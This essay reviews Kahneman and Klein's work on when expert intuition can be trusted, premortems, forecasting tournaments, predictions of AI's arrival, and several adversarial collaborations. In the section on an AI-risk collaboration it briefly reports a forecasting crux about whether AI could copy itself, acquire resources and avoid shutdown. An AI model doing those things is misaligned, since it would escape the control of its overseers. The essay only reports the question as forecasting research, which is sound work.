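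Klein's objection applies less to a list of this kind, but it still applies, because someone has to judge whether the leader has swayed the group. Neither man cited a trial of checklists in business decisions. Researchers could randomly assign some investment committees to use Kahneman's list, then compare their confidence and results with those of other committees.

Nori and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence from software. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A language model working alone fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. A version that gave the model five roles considered from the start that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and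 a language model differs from a board of directors, but the case shows how a required step can stop a decision-maker from following a first idea too far.

Both men supported the premortem, an exercise Klein devised. A team about to adopt a plan imagines that the plan has already failed disastrously. Each member takes two minutes to write down all the reasons for the failure. A facilitator then collects these from each person in turn, starting with the leader.

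Kahneman and Klein give two reasons to expect a premortem to work. First, they cite 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington for the finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. Second, the exercise makes it safe to criticise. People tend to keep doubts to themselves as an organisation commits to a plan, but in a premortem the person who spots a problem looks clever instead of disloyal.

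The 1989 finding supports only part of the case for premortems, because a longer list of reasons may not lead to a better decision. A full test would compare the results of similar projects with and without a premortem. Kahneman guessed that the exercise would rarely cause a team to abandon its plan but would usually lead to useful changes. He also said that executives loved the premortem but hardly ever applied his other ideas, because they did not want anyone to question their judgment. Executives may accept the premortem because it seldom threatens their plans. If so, it can improve a decent plan with little effort but is unlikely to stop a team from going ahead with a bad one.

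### Forecasting politics

Kahneman and Klein agreed that long-range political forecasting takes place, to a good approximation, in a zero-validity environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They cited a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, published in 2005, in which highly educated experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They also pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that could have been female. The twentieth century would have been very different if they had been, but nobody can say how.

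"Zero" may be too strong, even on Tetlock's evidence. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) reports that simple algorithms, including ones that just extended past trends, beat all the groups of experts in Tetlock's study. That suggests some regularity in the environment. Kokotajlo gives no separate scores for short and long horizons, though, so the algorithms may have beaten the experts mainly on nearer events.

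Later evidence on short-term forecasts is much more favourable to forecasters. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament with hundreds of questions about world events. Most concerned events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers using thousands of volunteers, won the tournament.

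The organisers used the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast is from what happened. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = 2 × (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. If such forecasts come true 80 per cent of the time, the average score is 0.32, which was roughly middling in the tournament. Random guessing would have scored 0.53 on the second year's questions, and the best individual that year scored 0.14.

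Luck alone cannot explain these results. The project called its top 2 per cent of forecasters "superforecasters," and about 70 per cent of them kept that status the following year. The researchers also gave randomly selected volunteers an hour of training, which improved accuracy in all four years.

So political events up to a year ahead are fairly predictable, and people can become good at predicting them. This fits well with the conditions Kahneman and Klein agreed on, because the questions had clear answers within months. It is weaker support for trusting intuition, because volunteers were trained to start from how often similar events had happened, and the best forecasters spent more time deliberating and revising their forecasts.

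The tournament cannot settle whether events can be predicted over long horizons. Kokotajlo thinks political events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead, but much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. Kahneman and Klein's distrust of long-term political intuition therefore still looks reasonable. Showing that nothing can be predicted that far ahead would require scoring long-range forecasts topic by topic, since some things, such as national borders, usually change slowly.

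### Predicting when advanced AI will arrive

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) applied this research to predictions of when a machine would match human mental abilities. They used Shanteau's review and Kahneman and Klein's paper to list the features of tasks that experts do well or badly. Predicting when AI will arrive seemed to have almost all the features of tasks that experts do badly. The event is unique, experts disagree about it, and most of them will never get feedback on their predictions. The only clear point in its favour was that people expect such predictions to contain some errors.

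Armstrong and Sotala then examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. Experts and non-experts seemed to make nearly identical predictions, often placing AI 15 to 25 years away. AI Impacts, a research group, later found that this comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they thought identified experts recorded how people had reached their predictions, and it marked those that relied on expert authority without further argument. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups.

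Armstrong produced new figures for four groups. AGI researchers work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with broad, human-like ability.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, although the percentages are based on very small numbers. The difference does not show which group is more accurate. AGI researchers may be optimistic because of what they know, or because optimists are more likely to choose the field.

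The argument from the features of the task still holds, because it never depended on the spreadsheet. It gives a good reason to distrust an expert's mere feeling about the date. The corrected figures also show AI researchers split between the near and the distant future, so many of them must be wrong. But the argument does not show that experts know no more than anyone else, and the spreadsheet error invalidated the evidence for that claim. The argument also applies less to experts who break the problem into parts or make interim predictions that others can check, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended. Scoring experts and outsiders on the same interim predictions would be a fairer test of whether expertise helps.

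## What the paper shows about collaboration between opponents

Kahneman invited Klein to write with him partly because he disliked the way psychologists usually argue. One side publishes a critique, the other replies, and the first responds again. In a 2022 lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman called this "angry science." Critics typically caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed. Hardly anyone concedes a point. Kahneman hated these exchanges so much that he stopped answering hostile papers, a policy Tversky thought irresponsible. Kahneman preferred adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree do research or write together.

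### Experiments that changed nobody's mind

Kahneman first tried collaborating with an opponent about forty years before the lecture, with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They were studying a visual effect and disagreed about attention's role in it. They had a joint conference talk to give in nine months, so he suggested settling the matter by experiment. He would design a study, get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it. The results came out as he had predicted, but within minutes she would find a plausible way to fit them to her theory. Eventually she designed a test of his theory. The result went against him, and he explained it away too. Neither changed their mind, and they took eight more years to publish the work.

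Kahneman used the phrase "15 IQ point benefit" for the ingenuity theorists suddenly show when a result goes against them. Before an experiment, it is hard to think of a new amendment that would save the theory from a possible bad result, so the theorist provisionally accepts the test as fair. Once the result is in, it is much easier to work backwards to an amendment that explains it. People can therefore agree to a test and later deny that it proved anything, acting in good faith both times.

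Kahneman's collaboration with Ralph Hertwig was more formal, because both men badly wanted to win and did not fully trust each other. Hertwig had worked with Gerd Gigerenzer, a persistent critic of Kahneman and Tversky. Kahneman and Hertwig asked Barbara Mellers, whom both trusted, to arbitrate.

They disagreed about Linda, a character Tversky and Kahneman had invented. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about social justice. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people make this mistake because Linda sounds more like a typical feminist bank teller than like a typical bank teller.

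Gigerenzer had argued that such errors can shrink or disappear when people estimate frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Hertwig added that "bank tellers and feminists" is ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. He thought the wording "and are" would remove both the ambiguity and the error. Kahneman predicted that the error would remain.

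Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, describe three experiments. Different students estimated each category, so none of them could compare the two numbers. In the first experiment, each student also answered an unrelated filler question about Linda. Hertwig then proposed an experiment with no filler, and Kahneman proposed one with five fillers in which students ranked the categories before estimating. These are the average estimates out of 100 women like Linda:

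| Category | One filler | No filler (Hertwig's proposal) | Five fillers (Kahneman's proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and feminists, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

With the wording "and are," the error disappeared in the experiment Hertwig proposed but returned in Kahneman's. Kahneman later said that theorists do not fully realise how much their choice of experiments favours their own view. Working with an opponent partly corrects for this, because the opponent pushes for experiments that might count against that view.

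Hertwig and Kahneman also both made mistakes. They had agreed that a third wording, "bank tellers who are feminists," would not produce the error, but it did in the first experiment. A second character, James, produced no error in that experiment, even with plain "and." The two men still disagreed at the end and wrote separate interpretations. Kahneman got some support from a later replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, in which Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested 1,032 people and found the error again for Linda.

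Mellers and colleagues also published a protocol for other opponents to follow. The arbiter records beforehand which results each side says would change its mind, at least somewhat. The arbiter also controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose another. The three authors presented the method as new, but in their *Erratum* (2001) they apologised to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had done something similar in 1988.

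### Writing with Klein

Kahneman had also tried a collaboration without experiments. Two former friends published an aggressive comment on one of his papers and turned down his offer to work together. He wrote a snide reply, but the day before it was due he proposed a joint article instead. In it they stated what they agreed on, then gave their conflicting views topic by topic. Kahneman thought the result was vastly better than the exchange of insults would have been. His paper with Klein has a similar structure.

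In *Conversations With Kahneman*, an essay written after Kahneman's death in March 2024, Klein says their work began in 2004 and lasted about six years. Kahneman remembered it taking six or seven. The paper appeared in September 2009, so at least one of these recollections must be slightly wrong.

Both men had to overcome objections from colleagues who did not want them to work together, which Kahneman found strange. At first each tried to persuade the other, but they soon gave this up as fruitless. The writing was slow. After a few years, Klein visited Kahneman's apartment in New York, thinking they were close to a final draft. Kahneman opened the door, smiled and said, "I am feeling mischievous today," meaning that he wanted to make major changes.

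Klein found this frustrating at times, but he trusted Kahneman's revisions. Kahneman told him about any change he thought Klein might dislike. This openness partly made up for the lack of an arbiter, since neither man had to search each draft for concessions he hadn't made. Klein also recalled that Kahneman never used his Nobel Prize to win an argument.

Kahneman and Klein have given different accounts of how much they agreed. In the paper, they say they were surprised to agree most of the time. Kahneman pushed hard for the subtitle, "A Failure to Disagree," but Klein later called it somewhat misleading because "we disagreed all the time." Kahneman told the online magazine Big Think that the article was "a bit in two voices," although they agreed on most things. These accounts are compatible if the two men argued constantly about wording and emphasis but accepted most of the same claims about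 when experts are right.

### Why they could agree

Kahneman and Klein agreed largely because they asked when intuition works instead of whether it works. Kahneman's work with officer cadets and Klein's with fire commanders lead to opposite conclusions about whether experts' intuitions are reliable, but a researcher can use both to study when they are. They pointed out that some professionals can be very skilled and others badly wrong without contradiction. The conflict arose because each camp had generalised from the professions it studied.

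Klein's experts often faced direct personal risks if they were overconfident. Kahneman, by contrast, was thinking of financiers, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts. They may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, which makes them confident, but feedback on their long-term errors is late, sparse and ambiguous.

Kahneman and Klein could agree easily because they had studied different kinds of experts. Klein could accept that a trader's hunch about a share is worthless without withdrawing anything he had said about firefighters, and Kahneman could admire the neonatal nurses without giving up his view of stock-picking. Hertwig and Kahneman could not divide the subject in this way because they had made opposite predictions about how people would answer the same question.

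Kahneman and Klein probably also found it easier to work together because they did not attempt an experiment. Kahneman admitted in 2022 that he only took challenges to his theories seriously if the experiments were done his way. Researchers in Klein's field doubted that laboratory tasks could reproduce the conditions in which experts decide. A joint experiment would have forced the two men to agree on a method first, while in a review each could keep his own evidence.

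### What stayed the same

Collaborating did not change Kahneman and Klein's tastes. They write that their sharpest differences were "emotional rather than intellectual." Klein enjoyed stories in which bureaucratic rules lead to stupid mistakes, while Kahneman enjoyed seeing smug experts embarrass themselves. Each also spent his time with colleagues who shared and reinforced his attitude.

Kahneman and Klein never agreed about the word "bias." At the end of the paper, Klein "still recoils" when people mention biases. In a later preface to Klein's talk *Insight*, Kahneman wrote that they disagreed on many things and that Klein was "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition." In 2024 Klein was still disappointed that Kahneman's field paid so little attention to the benefits of heuristics. The dispute is mainly about emphasis, because Tversky and Kahneman had written in 1974 that heuristics are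 generally quite useful but sometimes lead to severe errors. But emphasis affects what researchers study, and those who find errors more interesting will collect more of them.

### How much their agreement is worth

The collaboration was a weak test of the theory. Kahneman and Klein only reviewed existing studies, so they made no prediction that could have failed. They had no arbiter, although Shanteau and Hogarth commented on drafts. They admitted that both, among others, had anticipated many of their conclusions. Two people also could not commit their fields to anything. By their own account, they had done little more than recognise that each field neglected what the other studied.

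Their agreement is still some evidence that they identified the right conditions, because each man had a motive to object to anything that favoured the other side. But opponents can share a mistake. Both men accepted the rule about when algorithms outperform people, and recent results in medicine fit it poorly.

Kahneman's main defence of the method is that science can advance without converting anyone. He borrowed an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a challenged theory may either improve or decline into excuses. Kahneman said that everyone eventually sees which is happening, except perhaps the theorist, and he included himself in this. After other researchers failed to replicate studies of behavioural priming, he publicly retracted the chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that relied on them, but then could not think of one important opinion he had changed as a result.

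Kahneman and Klein's paper is useful even if the two psychologists don't like the same stories about experts. It supplies questions that a manager can ask about an experienced colleague's work and training when deciding whether to trust the colleague's hunch, and both camps can use them. Armstrong and Sotala could apply them to predictions about AI without first taking a side. But a joint statement like this cannot settle a dispute in which the two sides expect different results from the same study.

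### A collaboration that tested predictions

Kahneman's last adversarial collaboration dealt with such a dispute. The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick designed to measure whether people stop to check an answer that comes to mind immediately. In 2020 Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel argued that it was just a mathematics test. They then joined Frederick, Kahneman and Andrew Meyer to test that claim.

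Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave 4,407 people eight puzzles with tempting wrong answers and eight mathematics problems of similar difficulty without them. If the puzzles measured only mathematical ability, they should not have predicted anything else better than the ordinary problems did. The puzzles were worse at predicting skill with numbers, but they explained:

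- 16 per cent more of the variation in beliefs, such as whether people accepted evolution or the paranormal;
- 30 per cent more of the variation in choices about risk and delayed rewards;
- 38 per cent more of the variation in scores on trick questions that needed no mathematics.

The researchers then told people which answers were wrong and let them try again. The average score on the puzzles rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. The new scores were better at predicting skill with numbers and worse at predicting choices about risk and delay. This makes sense if the original scores partly measured whether people noticed the trap, which they no longer had to do themselves.

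Attali and Bar-Hillel publicly endorsed a conclusion that contradicted their own published claim. That is a much clearer outcome than Kahneman got with Treisman or Hertwig. It is not quite final, because the strongest claims depend on a statistical correction for measurement error, and because Meyer and colleagues added the test of numerical skill after registering their plan.

Shared tests are harder to design when theories address different things. The Templeton Foundation is spending $20 million on five large adversarial collaborations about consciousness, in which neutral laboratories collect the data. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), from a collaboration in the same field, notes that researchers who want every theory to make a prediction may end up testing something peripheral to the theories.

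### A collaboration on AI risk

A larger group tried to narrow a disagreement about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of work by 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts in the subject. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds the most and would usually be known by 2030.

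| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Neither group moved far towards the other, and many participants did not attribute their changes of view to the discussions. One of the best cruxes was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Resolving it would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1 per cent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1 per cent.

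The groups probably did not simply misunderstand each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the researchers, said nothing suggested that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived.

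As with Kahneman and Klein, the two sides came much closer when they answered a different question, and their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were similar. This question also covered more outcomes, including a large fall in population or well-being, so the longer period does not explain all of the agreement. The practical dispute remains, because a government deciding what to do now needs to know whether the danger is decades or centuries away.

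### How often opponents finish, and whether they change their minds

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) provide the best evidence on what usually happens when opponents collaborate. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects replied. About 34 per cent said that they or their opponent had changed their views, 24 per cent said nobody had, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. No one thought the results favoured the opponent more. Five people complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough.

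Most participants said the work was harder than an ordinary project but better than their other research. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, though nine of them only under the right circumstances. When asked about personal conflict, they most often said there had been none.

These replies probably make the method look better than it is. Everyone who answered Isch and colleagues' survey had finished or nearly finished a project, and none had given up, so the survey cannot show how often adversarial collaborations fail. It also relied on people to report whether they had changed their minds. Asking for their views before and after the project would have been more reliable.

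Participants in a newer project did move closer together. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Two camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models organised the competing claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers refined. The error did grow, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. The researchers did not run a comparison without AI, so the clear result may have contributed more to the convergence than the language models did.
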